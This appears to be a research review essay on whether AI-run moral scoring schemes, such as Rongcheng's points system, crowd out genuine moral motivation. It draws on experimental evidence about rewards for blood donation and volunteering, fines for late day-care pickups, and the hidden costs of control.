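# Do AI-Run Scores of Moral Conduct Crowd Out Genuine Moral Motivation?

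## What an AI-run moral score is and what crowding out means

An AI-run moral score is a number, grade or list status that software assigns to a person from records of how well or badly they have behaved. Rongcheng, a city on the east coast of China, set up a well-known scheme of roughly this kind. Every adult resident started with 1,000 points. Residents gained points for volunteer work or giving blood and lost them for breaking traffic rules, and the city graded them from AAA to D based on their totals, according to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*.

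A scheme like this may well produce more good conduct, but it may also weaken people's moral reasons for behaving well. Someone who gives blood because patients need it may start giving for the points once donations earn them, or may stop giving. Economists and psychologists call this weakening of motives crowding out, and they have argued about it since the 1970s. Nearly all their evidence comes from cash, fines, prizes and praise. Very little comes from moral scores, and even less from scores that an AI system computes. For each finding, it therefore matters what kind of incentive the researchers studied and whether they measured motives or only behaviour.

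### From a record to a reward

Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) argue in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* that a system of this kind needs a way to identify individuals, a store of information about each of them, and a way to deliver rewards or penalties automatically. It usually needs a score as well. They use "social machine" for an arrangement in which people perform some of the operations, as workers do on an assembly line. Existing moral scores fit that description rather well.

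The information can come from measurement, such as location data or payments, or from other people's judgments, such as a customer's rating of a driver. AI can take over some of the collection, for example by recognising faces on camera. In Jiakuang Majia, a village in Rongcheng, Yang Qiuyun did it with pen and paper. Nectar Gan reported that Yang, one of ten "information gatherers", walked the village every day and wrote down who had done what for the community.

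Someone or something must then decide whether an act counts as good or bad. Rongcheng had a rulebook with more than 200 ways to gain or lose points. Some had little to do with the scored person's own conduct. Two villagers, for example, received ten points each for having a son in the army. A rulebook covers only the acts its drafters thought of, whereas a language model can label any act described to it. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) instructed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as an "assessment engine" and mark a player's move in a three-player game as good or bad, with a reason of at most 15 words. It put each case to the models 50 times. The players were hypothetical, so the study shows that a model can classify moves but not how people respond to being classified. A model's labels may also be inconsistent. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings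 in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), two small models' ratings varied with the user's identity, so in a live scheme the same act could lose one resident more points than another.

Weighting puts different acts on a single scale. In Yang's village, eight hours spent installing a basketball hoop earned two points and a donated television worth 3,000 yuan (US$445) earned 30, so an hour of labour counted for about as much as a gift of 25 yuan. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found similar point values in city rulebooks. Yiwu gives two points for a donation of between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan and takes one away for ignoring a traffic signal. Changde gives 20 for a charitable donation and takes 30 for smoking where the city bans it. A clerk could do these sums, but Hangzhou, whose scheme has more than five million registered users, probably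 uses a more complex model, which it has a big-data laboratory to test and refine. If machine learning sets the weights anywhere, it is in a city like Hangzhou, but outsiders cannot check because the city does not disclose how its model works.

Publishing a score shows it to a person's neighbours. Jiakuang Majia, for example, put red stars and flags beside villagers' names on a public notice board. An operator could keep the same rewards but show each score only to its owner. A score can strengthen or weaken people's motives only if they know about it, and in the urban centre of Rongcheng few people in the street had heard of the system after seven years of official promotion.

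Finally, scores carry consequences. High scorers in the village received extra rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee. City schemes offer parking discounts, library loans without a deposit and medical treatment before payment. Chen and Grossklags found that the published rules for individuals focus on rewards and often do not mention penalties for a low score. Their study uses public documents, so it describes how officials designed the schemes but does not measure residents' motives or behaviour. These schemes are local, and China has no single national score for each citizen. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* describes the points pilots as discontinued or limited.

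### Moral, extrinsic and image motivation

A villager might spend eight hours working on a basketball hoop because the children need one. This is moral motivation, the readiness to do something because it is right or helps others, without reward, penalty or audience. The villager might also want the two points and the cooking oil they bring. These are extrinsic incentives, which are rewards or penalties that somebody else attaches to an act. Or the villager might enjoy seeing a star go up on the notice board. This is image motivation, the wish to be thought well of by others or by oneself.

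Most good deeds probably have mixed motives. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by Bénabou and Tirole, presents an economic model in which each person acts on a mix of intrinsic, extrinsic and reputational motives that nobody else can observe. Onlookers must guess at the mix from the act and its circumstances. A scoring system is in the same position, because it has records of acts, not motives.

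Psychologists mostly study intrinsic motivation, which is a little different from moral motivation. *Do incentives undermine intrinsic motivation?*, a study of people living with HIV in Tanzania, gives the usual definition: doing an activity for the joy or other good feelings that come from doing it. Solving a puzzle for fun fits this definition, but returning a lost wallet or visiting a difficult relative often does not, since people do these things out of duty, without any pleasure. Economists tend to use a concept that is too broad. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) use "social preferences" to cover altruism, fairness and ethical commitment, but also the pleasure of giving and the wish to be a certain kind of person, which here counts as image motivation. Results about either concept are relevant to moral motivation but don't quite measure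 it.

### Where the idea of crowding out comes from

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would make people less willing to give it. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow reviewed his book and saw no reason why a higher price would not increase the supply. Around the same time, the psychologist Edward Deci independently found in laboratory experiments that paying students reduced their interest in puzzles. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey combined the two lines of research in the 1990s. Frey and Jegen (2000) explain in *Motivation Crowding Theory* that he also broadened the claim to say that rules and penalties can damage motives, as rewards can, and that any of these may also strengthen them, which is called crowding in.

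Deci's explanation, which he developed with Richard Ryan, is called cognitive evaluation theory. According to the theory, the effect of a reward or feedback depends on how a person experiences it. Feedback informs people when they learn from it that they are doing well, so they feel more competent and their own motive grows. It controls them when they feel it as pressure towards a particular result, so they begin to see the reward as their reason for acting and their own motive shrinks. Small changes of wording can matter. Telling people that they are doing well tends to inform them, but adding that they should keep it up tends to control them. Feedback can also discourage people by convincing them that they are no good at something.

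A moral score could do any of this. A resident may see a star on the notice board as thanks or as pressure, and may see a low grade as proof that trying is pointless. Frey and Jegen retell a story from Deci about a girl in a violin class whose teachers introduced gold stars for time spent practising. She stopped practising new, difficult pieces and played easy ones she already knew. This is only an anecdote about music, but it involved no money, so it is closer to a moral score than most of the experiments are.

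Psychologists have disputed whether crowding out is real. In the 1990s Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger pooled the published experiments and concluded that it was largely a myth. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with their own analysis of 128 studies. They objected that Cameron's group had dropped nearly 20 percent of the relevant studies as outliers and had included dull tasks, for which people have no motivation to lose. On interesting tasks, they found that tangible rewards reliably reduced intrinsic motivation. Frey and Jegen side with Deci's group, and the point about dull tasks is a good one. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect, since some experimenters have found that motivation changed when people's sense of competence or control did not.

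Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, later specified more narrowly where crowding out occurs. They found strong psychological evidence of crowding out for simple tasks that people already did willingly, and economic evidence for a wider range of behaviour where the parties' interests conflict. The evidence on volunteers remains mixed. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) cites one field study in which payment reduced volunteers' effort and another in which it did not undermine the motivation of programmers working on the Apache web server.

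### Crowding out and the net effect

A reward can crowd out moral motivation even when it increases the behaviour it rewards. Suppose 40 of a town's 100 people give to a local charity because they think they ought to. The town introduces a reward, which brings in 15 new donors but leads 10 of the original 40 to stop giving because they no longer see it as a duty. The net effect on behaviour is a gain of five donors. An official who counts donors will report a success, but ten people have lost their moral motive. If the town then withdraws the reward, the 15 new donors stop giving, and the charity is left with 30 donors unless the ten return.

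The average donor in the town is also less dutiful than before, partly because 15 of the 45 donors never gave from duty. This part of the decline is a composition effect, a change in who gives rather than in anyone's motives. A survey of donors alone would not separate it from crowding out.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes express the difference between the two effects in a short formula. Let λ₀ stand for the strength of a person's values when there is no reward. A reward of size s adds s to the benefit of contributing, and it may also change what the values are worth, in two ways: by a fixed proportion λc as soon as any reward is present, and by a further proportion λm for each unit of reward. The total effect per unit of reward is then

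1 + λ₀(λc/s + λm).

The 1 is the direct effect of the reward on someone whose values don't change. If the whole expression is below 1, there is crowding out. If it is below 0, the reward reduces the good conduct it was meant to increase, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call strong crowding out. Suppose λ₀ is 10, λc is −0.3 and λm is zero. A reward of any size then removes 3 units of moral motive, so a reward smaller than 3 leaves the person with less reason to contribute than before. A reward of 2 lowers their total motive by 1, while a reward of 5 raises it by 2. The loss of moral motive also grows with λ₀, so it is largest for the people who cared most.

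An experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala suggests that a reward can increase contributions while weakening the motive to give. They had 192 students in Germany contribute to a common pot, in some rounds with a bonus for the highest contributor. Purely selfish players would have put in 25 units without a bonus and 50 with the larger bonus. The students put in 37 and 53. Contributions therefore rose by 16 units, but the margin over selfish play shrank from 12 units to 3. The experiment used a cash prize in a laboratory, with no AI and no lasting record of anyone's conduct. The researchers observed only contributions, so the loss of motive is an inference from the shrinking margin. That inference depends on the calculation of what a selfish player would do, and it would count a student who gave too much by misunderstanding the game as generous.

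### How researchers try to detect a motive

That inference belongs to a wider family of methods in which researchers take away payment, penalties and observers and see who still does the good deed. The weakness is that people still observe themselves, and may act well to protect their self-image. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which participants could choose not to find out how their decisions affected someone else. Many who had looked like altruists took that option and then acted selfishly. They had apparently wanted to think of themselves as generous, and could still do so if they didn't know the effect of their choices. A city-wide score also makes such methods hard to use, because once it is running residents may have few moments when they are sure nobody is recording them. Researchers would need to have measured their conduct before the launch.

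Another approach is to introduce a reward, stop it, and watch what people do next. Deci did this in 1971 with a puzzle called the Soma cube. He paid half his students a dollar for each solution, ended the payments, then left the room and secretly observed how everyone spent the free time. The students he had paid played with the puzzle less. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello used a version closer to moral conduct. Children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40 percent after the experimenters had rewarded them with a toy.

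A drop of this kind can have other causes. People get bored with a task or resent losing a payment they had come to expect. Frey and Jegen retell a fable that illustrates this. A Jewish tailor pays the rowdies who jeer at his shop a dime, the next day a nickel, and then a penny, at which point they refuse to jeer for so little and leave. Perhaps the coins had replaced their original motive, or perhaps the pay cut just insulted them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes accept that when effects outlast an incentive, the explanation is usually something other than a lasting change in what people value.

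Researchers can also ask people why they act as they do, but people describe their own motives favourably. In an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, respondents put environmental performance near the top of what they wanted from a car and social status near the bottom. When asked what their neighbours wanted, they reversed the order. Some people may not know their own reasons. When Arie Kruglanski and colleagues asked 36 children why they had played certain games, only two mentioned the reward they had received for playing.

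Another way to ask people about their motivation is to pose a hypothetical choice, but they can answer generously without giving up any money. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) reports a field experiment that used charitable incentives to get people to walk more. Before and after the programme, participants said how much they would donate in an imaginary situation, and their answers did not detectably change under any of the incentive schemes. Their moral motivation may have held steady, or the question may have been too easy to answer generously for a change to show.

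## Rewards for good deeds: blood donation and volunteering

Rongcheng gave residents points for donating blood, the standard example in arguments about crowding out. The researchers who tested for crowding out offered people cash, a gift card, a lottery ticket or a day off work, and counted how many came to donate. They did not use scores or AI. They nearly always measured behaviour, so most of what they say about motives is inference.

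### What Titmuss claimed

Titmuss compared Britain, where all blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, which relied mostly on paid donors. According to Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, he thought paid blood would be more dangerous, because donors who wanted the money would hide their illnesses, and more expensive, because more of it would be wasted. He also thought that a market in blood would leave people less free to give out of regard for strangers. Niza, Tung and Marteau say he did not predict that payment would shrink the supply of blood, though many later writers thought he did.

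This last claim comes closest to crowding out, but he had little evidence for it. He cited a survey from the Soviet Union in which 72 percent of donors said they would carry on if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often. These answers do not show what the same donors would have done if nobody had ever paid them. His book was still influential. In 1975 the World Health Assembly urged member states to rely on unpaid donors, although by 2006 only 49 of 124 countries surveyed had made this their standard.

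Most later researchers tested the prediction about supply, which is easier to check. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would call a fall in donations strong crowding out, but steady or rising donations would not rule out some loss of moral motivation.

### Fifty kronor in Gothenburg

*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) reports an experiment with 262 students in Gothenburg who were not yet blood donors. Sweden requires new donors to pass a health examination, and the researchers had a bus waiting to take volunteers to the hospital for it. They randomly assigned the students to three rooms. Students in the first room were offered nothing for taking the examination, those in the second were offered 50 kronor (then about $7), and those in the third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The table shows how many agreed to take the examination.

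| Offer | Women | Men | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% (28 of 54) | 29% (10 of 35) | 43% (38 of 89) |
| 50 kronor | 30% (15 of 50) | 37% (13 of 35) | 33% (28 of 85) |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to charity | 53% (26 of 49) | 33% (13 of 39) | 44% (39 of 88) |

Across all students, the drop from 43 to 33 percent could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The drop among women was larger and less likely to be chance (p = 0.02), while slightly more men agreed when offered money. Mellström and Johannesson had not expected a difference between the sexes or designed the study to find one. When they controlled for the students' faculties, the evidence for the drop among women weakened (p = 0.06). Niza and colleagues add that larger studies have not reproduced the difference. This small subgroup result has probably received more attention than the evidence justifies.

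A student who took the plain 50 kronor could have given it to the same charity, so on a simple view of motives the charity option should have made no difference. Yet the women responded very differently to the two offers. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that payment makes it harder to show others that you are a good person, and that giving the money away restores the signal. If they are right, the payment interfered with image motivation and may not have affected moral motivation. Nobody in the paid group gave the money as a reason for refusing, but this is weak evidence because people who care how they look would be unlikely to say so.

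The experiment measured willingness to take an examination, which is a reasonable stand-in for giving blood. Of the people the hospital examined and approved during those sessions, 78 percent gave blood within a year, compared with the county's usual 60 percent. Three quarters of the people examined came from the experiment. A more serious problem is that the ethics committee made the researchers tell students beforehand that the study was about attitudes to blood donation. Students who came knew the topic and may have answered as they thought they should.

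### Rewards at real blood drives

*Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012), by contrast, found that rewards increased blood donations, and that more valuable rewards increased them more. The study analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and included a field experiment. The share of donors whom the Red Cross had to turn away did not rise. However, a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have donated at a nearby drive without a reward, so counting donations only at the rewarded drive would overestimate the net effect.

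*Rewarding Altruism?* (2011), by the same economists, describes an experiment with nearly 100,000 people. Some people who were offered a reward for donating blood brought others along, so counting only the invited donors would miss some of the added donations. Others moved their next donation forward to collect the reward, so donations dipped for a while after the offer ended. Even after accounting for both effects, the rewards increased the amount of blood donated.

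Macis later summarised the field evidence from Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of the 19 rewards researchers had tried, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, all except a free cholesterol test increased donations. The day off, which Italy grants to employees who give blood, raised annual donations by 40 percent, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*.

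In *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues compared several ways of recruiting new blood donors in Argentina. Information, social incentives and low-value rewards did not increase donations, but more valuable rewards did.

The most useful of these studies on the question of motives comes from Zurich, where the blood service had never rewarded its donors. In the summer of 2006, it sent invitations to 11,320 previous donors. For *Blood Donations and Incentives* (2019), Goette and Stutzer added a postcard to some of the invitations. One version only said blood was short, one also offered a free cholesterol test, and one offered a lottery ticket worth five francs. The donors did not know they were in an experiment.

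The lottery ticket raised the share of people who gave blood by 5.6 percentage points, from a base of 46 percent. The whole increase came from people who had often ignored earlier invitations. About 30 percent of them would normally have come, and the ticket added around 8 points. It made essentially no difference to the most reliable donors, who had accepted all of their last four invitations. More than 80 percent of them gave blood that summer, so there was plenty of room for a decline. If rewards do the most damage to the people who care most, donations in this group should have fallen at least somewhat.

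Niza and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that rewards had no impact. They found only seven published randomised experiments, with 93,328 participants in total, and could combine the results of five. Across those five, the offer of a reward multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63.

That conclusion is too strong. At Zurich's base rate of 46 percent, an odds ratio of 1.22 would mean that about 51 percent gave blood, almost exactly the rate with the lottery ticket. The interval runs from about 44 to 58 percent. The pooled estimate is therefore consistent with the field studies on the likely size of the effect but is too imprecise to exclude zero. Macis's tally also has weaknesses. Counting 18 successes out of 19 gives a small effect as much weight as a large one, and he and his co-authors ran several of the studies they counted.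 Still, neither review contains much evidence that rewards reduce the amount of blood people give.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the early evidence came from asking people what they would do. Mellström and Johannesson mention a 1973 study in which economics students said whether they would give blood at various prices, and fewer were willing at the lowest price than for free. Donors in an Italian town told researchers that they would stop giving if they received ten euros in cash. Such answers predict behaviour poorly. In surveys, donors rated free cholesterol tests among the most attractive rewards, but the tests were the only reward that had no effect when blood services offered them.

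This does not explain Gothenburg, where the offer was real and the bus was outside. Macis argues that the students there worried more about how they looked because they knew researchers were observing them. Donors in Zurich got their offer by post and gave blood at a medical centre where nobody they knew was likely to see them. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

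Whether the reward is cash may also matter. The field researchers mostly gave gift cards, T-shirts or time, and presented them as thanks. In the Italian survey, the donors who objected to ten euros in cash did not object to a voucher of the same value. When Niza and colleagues compared types of reward, vouchers looked a little better than gifts, but the comparison rested on two studies of each and one of cash, too few to settle the question.

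Whether people have given blood before does not consistently predict how they respond to payment. The women in Gothenburg were new donors, and payment put them off. In a 1973 experiment by Upton that Macis describes, by contrast, an offer of payment attracted people who had never given and put off those who had. Upton had mentioned the payment while recruiting, so it may have affected who took part. Niza and colleagues found no difference between new and regular donors. In Zurich, where everyone had given before, the useful distinction was between reliable and unreliable donors.

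### Paying volunteers

The evidence on volunteers is less favourable to rewards. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) studied 180 Israeli pupils who went from house to house in pairs collecting for charity. One group heard only a speech about the importance of the work. The researchers promised a second group 1 percent of what they collected and a third group 10 percent. They paid both from separate funds so that the charities lost nothing. On average, the unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels, those promised 1 percent collected 154, and those promised 10 percent collected 219.

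The drop from 239 to 154 shekels is strong crowding out, much larger than anything in the blood studies. The commission on 154 shekels was only about a shekel and a half, so the pupils may have felt insulted, or taken the low pay as a sign that the work was not very important. A higher rate recovered most of the loss. With only 30 pairs in each group, the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. The experiment also measured money collected, which depends on householders' generosity as well as the pupils' effort.

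*Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?* (Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette, 1999) found a similar pattern in survey data on Swiss volunteers. Those who received some payment worked about four hours a month less than otherwise expected, although larger payments went with longer hours. The payments were not randomly assigned, and organisations may pay for the jobs that volunteers are least keen to do. In that case, the payment would not have caused the low hours. Goette later found no harm from rewards among blood donors in Zurich, where he could assign them himself.

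Both studies suggest that the mere presence of a reward can make people less willing to help, but that a large enough reward can make up for this. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's formula, λc represents the effect of the reward's presence. The Zurich lottery ticket fits this idea poorly, since it was worth only five francs and still increased blood donations.

### Looking for damage to motives

Some of the blood researchers also tracked donors after the rewards ended. Lacetera and colleagues found one sign of harm in their 2011 experiment, where people given a surprise gift card when they came to give blood were less likely to donate afterwards than people given nothing. The card could not have been their reason for coming, so it may have changed how they saw the donation they had just made. They may also have expected another card and been disappointed when the next invitation did not mention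 one.

Goette and Stutzer followed their donors for up to 15 months and found no later fall in donations, with estimates precise enough to rule out even a small one. However, the blood service insisted on treating everyone equally, so donors who had not heard about the lottery ticket also got one when they arrived. The study therefore compared people who expected a reward with people who were surprised by one. If surprise rewards do harm, as the American result suggests, both groups could have lost some motivation and the comparison would not show it.

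The strongest evidence against lasting harm concerns vaccination. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) studied Swedes whom researchers had randomly offered money for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Using national vaccination records and surveys, the team found no harm to later vaccination, trust, perceived safety or people's morals more generally, and could rule out even small effects. Telling Americans that their states had run payment schemes did no harm either.

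This study deserves more weight than most because it was large and was designed to test for the harms critics had predicted. But it tested a single payment for a single act, vaccination, which people choose partly to protect themselves. It shows that one payment need not make people less moral, but years of payment for many kinds of good deeds could have a different effect.

In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025), Lancker, Iyer and colleagues tried to isolate the loss of motivation while the reward was still in place. They visited 104 villages in northern Senegal and had 2,058 people play two donation games with real money. In one game, each person received 1,200 CFA francs (about $2) and chose how much to give to a local school, mosque or clinic. In the other, each person received 1,000 francs, plus another 200 if they gave at least 200.

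Someone who gives 500 francs in the game without a bonus would earn the bonus in the other game by giving just 200. Giving more brings no further reward, and they end up with the same 1,200 francs to divide in both games. If they care about the school equally in both, they should still give 500.

Lancker and colleagues put this into a model. Let g be the amount a person gives, b the bonus, and I(g, b) the satisfaction they get from giving, which economists call warm glow. Above the 200-franc threshold, giving responds to the bonus as follows:

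dg/db = −I_gb / (v_GG + u_xx + I_gg).

The three terms at the bottom are all negative and describe how quickly people tire of more public good, more private money and more warm glow. I_gb is the change the bonus makes to the warm glow from giving one more franc. Giving therefore falls if I_gb is negative, meaning the bonus has made each further franc less satisfying to give, and rises if I_gb is positive.

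Giving fell with the bonus. People who had given between 200 and 1,000 francs without it gave 13 percent less with it, an average of 386 francs instead of 441. The drop was larger among people who had given more, and among wealthier and better-educated households. It was also much larger when people played the game without the bonus first.

A simpler explanation, though, is that people may decide what share of the money in their hands to give, and in the bonus game they started with only 1,000 francs. Across the whole sample, they gave 40 percent of their starting money without the bonus and 41 percent with it. Lancker and colleagues reply that this should happen whichever game came first, whereas the fall appeared mainly when the bonus came second. But their own estimates suggest that people also tend to give less in any second game, which weakens this reply. With only two games per person,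 the design cannot fully separate these effects.

The order of the games was another problem. A coin toss should have decided it, but 69 percent of people played the game without the bonus first, probably because some interviewers skipped the toss. The results held up among the five interviewers whose records looked properly random. The finding about generous givers is less secure, because anyone who happens to give an unusually large amount in one game will probably give less in another, with or without a bonus. The experiment was a clever attempt to measure motive through behaviour, but the size of the loss is uncertain, and there may have been none.

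### What people think of the reward

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in which rewards people consider acceptable. A day off for giving blood may seem decent in one country and slightly shameful in another. Graf, Merz and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior*, tested this idea with survey answers from 26,192 people in 28 European countries. They compared the rewards each country offered, and how acceptable people there found them, with whether respondents had ever given blood.

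Europeans were more comfortable with rewarding blood donors with time off than with money. Where donors could get time off, people were more likely to have given blood if their country approved of the practice, which supports the theory. People were less likely to have given blood in countries with financial rewards, and more likely in countries that approved of such rewards. But the theory predicts that approval changes the relationship between the reward and donation, and the results showed no detectable change for financial rewards, so the theory remains unproven for money.

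It is also hard to tell cause from effect. A country may introduce payments because it is short of donors, and people who grow up with a reward may come to approve of it. The survey asked whether people had ever given blood, so some had probably done so before the current rewards existed. Even so, the idea could help explain why a voucher and its value in cash can have different effects, which neither price nor a general dislike of rewards can explain.

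### From gift cards to points

The benefits that Chinese cities attach to a good score, such as parking discounts and library loans without a deposit, look more like gift cards and days off than cash. Judging by the blood donation studies, a city that gives points for an act will probably get more of it, mainly from people who seldom did it before. Some of the gain may come from people switching from similar acts that earn no points. If the benefits are too small to matter, there may be no gain, and the study of Israeli pupils suggests that a token reward can be worse than none.

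Grades raise the problem that Lancker and colleagues studied. Someone who has already reached the top grade may get nothing for further good deeds, like a villager who has given the first 200 francs. Whether they would keep giving as before depends on their remaining motives. The Senegalese results give some reason to worry that they wouldn't, though the reliable donors in Zurich are some cause for optimism.

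Titmuss's worry about concealment also applies to scoring systems. Macis notes that blood services usually rewarded everyone who came to donate, including people they turned away, so ineligible donors had no need to lie. This may be one reason the field studies found no decline in safety. A scoring system usually awards points for the recorded act itself and deducts them for bad conduct, which gives people a reason to hide things.

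Other features of a score have no counterpart in these experiments. A resident who ignores a scoring scheme may fall behind the neighbours, while a donor in Zurich could throw the postcard away and lose nothing. A score may also last for years and cover hundreds of acts, unlike the Zurich offer, which lasted three months and covered one. If a score is public, it is more like the room in Gothenburg, where payment seemed to do harm, than the private letters in Zurich.

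An operator worried about crowding out moral motivation could copy the charity option by letting residents give their benefits to a good cause. In Gothenburg, 29 of the 39 students who agreed under that offer gave the money away. The evidence for this idea still comes mainly from about 50 women in each group, who were deciding about a single payment of $7.

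## Fines and monitoring, and what remains when they stop

Scoring schemes deduct points as well as award them, and both require watching people. Researchers have studied fines in day-care centres, control in laboratories and electronic monitoring in hospitals, and some kept collecting data after the fine or monitoring ended. None set out to study an AI-run moral score, although the hospital monitoring came close to one. Nearly all the studies recorded behaviour or stated opinions rather than motives.

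### A fine for late parents

In 1998, ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children, but the contract set no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, which the centre added to their monthly bill. Twelve weeks later, they removed the fine without explanation and kept counting for another four weeks. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

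| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–12, fine in force | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, fine in force | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled at the centres with the fine and hardly fell when it ended. Each centre had about 34 children and so roughly 170 pickups a week, most of them still on time. The study covered only ten centres, but luck is an unlikely explanation. The six centres with the fine had the six largest increases, and if the fine had no effect, the chance of that was 1 in 210.

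The study's title gives the best-known explanation, which is that parents treat the fine as a price. Say a parent values an extra half-hour at work at 15 shekels, but would feel guilt worth 30 for keeping a teacher waiting. This parent comes on time, because lateness would leave them 15 shekels worse off. A fine of 10 would deter them further if the guilt remained. But if the fine leads them to see the teacher's wait as a service with a price, and they stop feeling guilty, lateness costs 10 and is worth 15, so they come late. When the centre drops the fine, the guilt does not return, and lateness is worth the full 15. A fine above 15 would have kept this parent punctual, but only while it lasted.

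Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, describe the idea as a change of framing, in which people come to treat a prohibition as a permission they can pay for. They ask whether charging for plastic bags might increase their use in the same way. The size of the Haifa fine may have encouraged parents to see it this way. Babysitters there earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about what one would have charged for the half-hour or so that late parents needed.

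Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do if they were late too often, and feared it might even expel the child. The fine led them to think the centre would do nothing worse. If the imagined parent faces, instead of guilt, a one-in-ten chance of an expulsion that would cost 300 shekels, the expected loss is again 30. Once the parent stops believing in the threat, they will pay 10 shekels to be late when lateness is worth 15 to them, and ending the fine does not restore that belief.

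The weekly counts fit this second explanation a little better. Lateness rose gradually after the fine began. The six centres averaged 6.5 late pickups in the first week, then 11, 14 and 17 in the next three, as if parents were testing how the centre would react. Guilt could also have worn off gradually, but it explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended only with an additional assumption, which Gneezy and Rustichini phrase as "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They also mention that lateness may spread by itself. A teacher already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for another, so each late parent gives the others less reason to hurry.

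"A Fine Is a Price" concludes that its data cannot refute either of the main explanations. The study is therefore good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but weak evidence that it did so by destroying a moral motive. Another experiment by the same researchers gives some support for a change of framing. They paid people 60 shekels to attempt 50 questions from an IQ test. Those offered a further tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. Beliefs about hidden penalties cannot explain that result, but the experiment did not test moral conduct.

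The day-care study covered only ten centres but has been very influential, with more than 2,000 citations according to *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. That paper retests the result by giving written versions of the day-care situation to workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Written scenarios are easy to vary, but the respondents did not have to leave work early to collect a child or face a teacher if they were late. Surveys of blood donors have shown that such answers can be poor predictors of behaviour.

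A scoring rulebook may have the same effect as the notice about the fine, because residents can look up how many points they lose for each offence. At Yiwu's rates, donating 3,000 yuan makes up for ignoring two traffic signals. Someone who used to feel bad about ignoring signals, or to worry about what the police might do, could decide that the lost points are the full penalty. But residents may not know who will look at their total later or how it will be used, and this uncertainty may keep them careful in a way that a flat fine of 10 shekels did not.

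### What people infer from a check

Monitoring and restrictions can affect motives even when they carry no penalty, because people draw conclusions about whoever imposed them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game for two anonymous players, an agent and a principal. The agent has 120 units of money and can give any amount to the principal, who receives double. Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to require a minimum gift. A selfish agent gives nothing unless required to, so a principal who expects selfishness should require the minimum.

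Principals who required a minimum gift often lost by it. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) recounts that when the minimum was 5 or 10 units, most agents gave less than they would have given freely, and the average gift fell. Most principals expected this and set no minimum. With a minimum of 20, the losses and gains roughly cancelled out. A minimum can raise some gifts and lower others. An agent who would have given nothing now has to give 10, but one who would have given 40 may respond by giving only 25. The second agent shows control aversion, the tendency to do less for someone who restricts or checks on you.

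The agents seem to have objected to the principal's decision more than to the limit itself. The negative effect vanished when the experimenters set the minimum instead of the principal. Most agents who reacted badly said they had taken the requirement as a sign of distrust. The experiment involved real money and no audience, so it comes closer to measuring a motive than the day-care study does. But people can refuse a favour to someone who has just insulted them without becoming less willing to do right in general, and the game cannot show whether the same agents would have been less generous to anyone else.

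Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and called the result an unsuccessful replication, although some agents again gave less under control. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions with 476 students from Jena in Germany and Trento in Italy. Control aversion appeared again, but it was usually too small to outweigh what principals gained from forcing selfish agents to give something. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner suspect that the original result depended a lot on who took part.

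After the game, the students also read descriptions of workplaces and said how motivated they would be in each. This time the original finding clearly reappeared, as students said they would be much less motivated under a controlling boss. When another 228 people played the game for a flat fee, so that generosity cost them nothing, control again did more harm than good. These results matter for survey research because people apparently object more strongly to control when objecting costs them no money.

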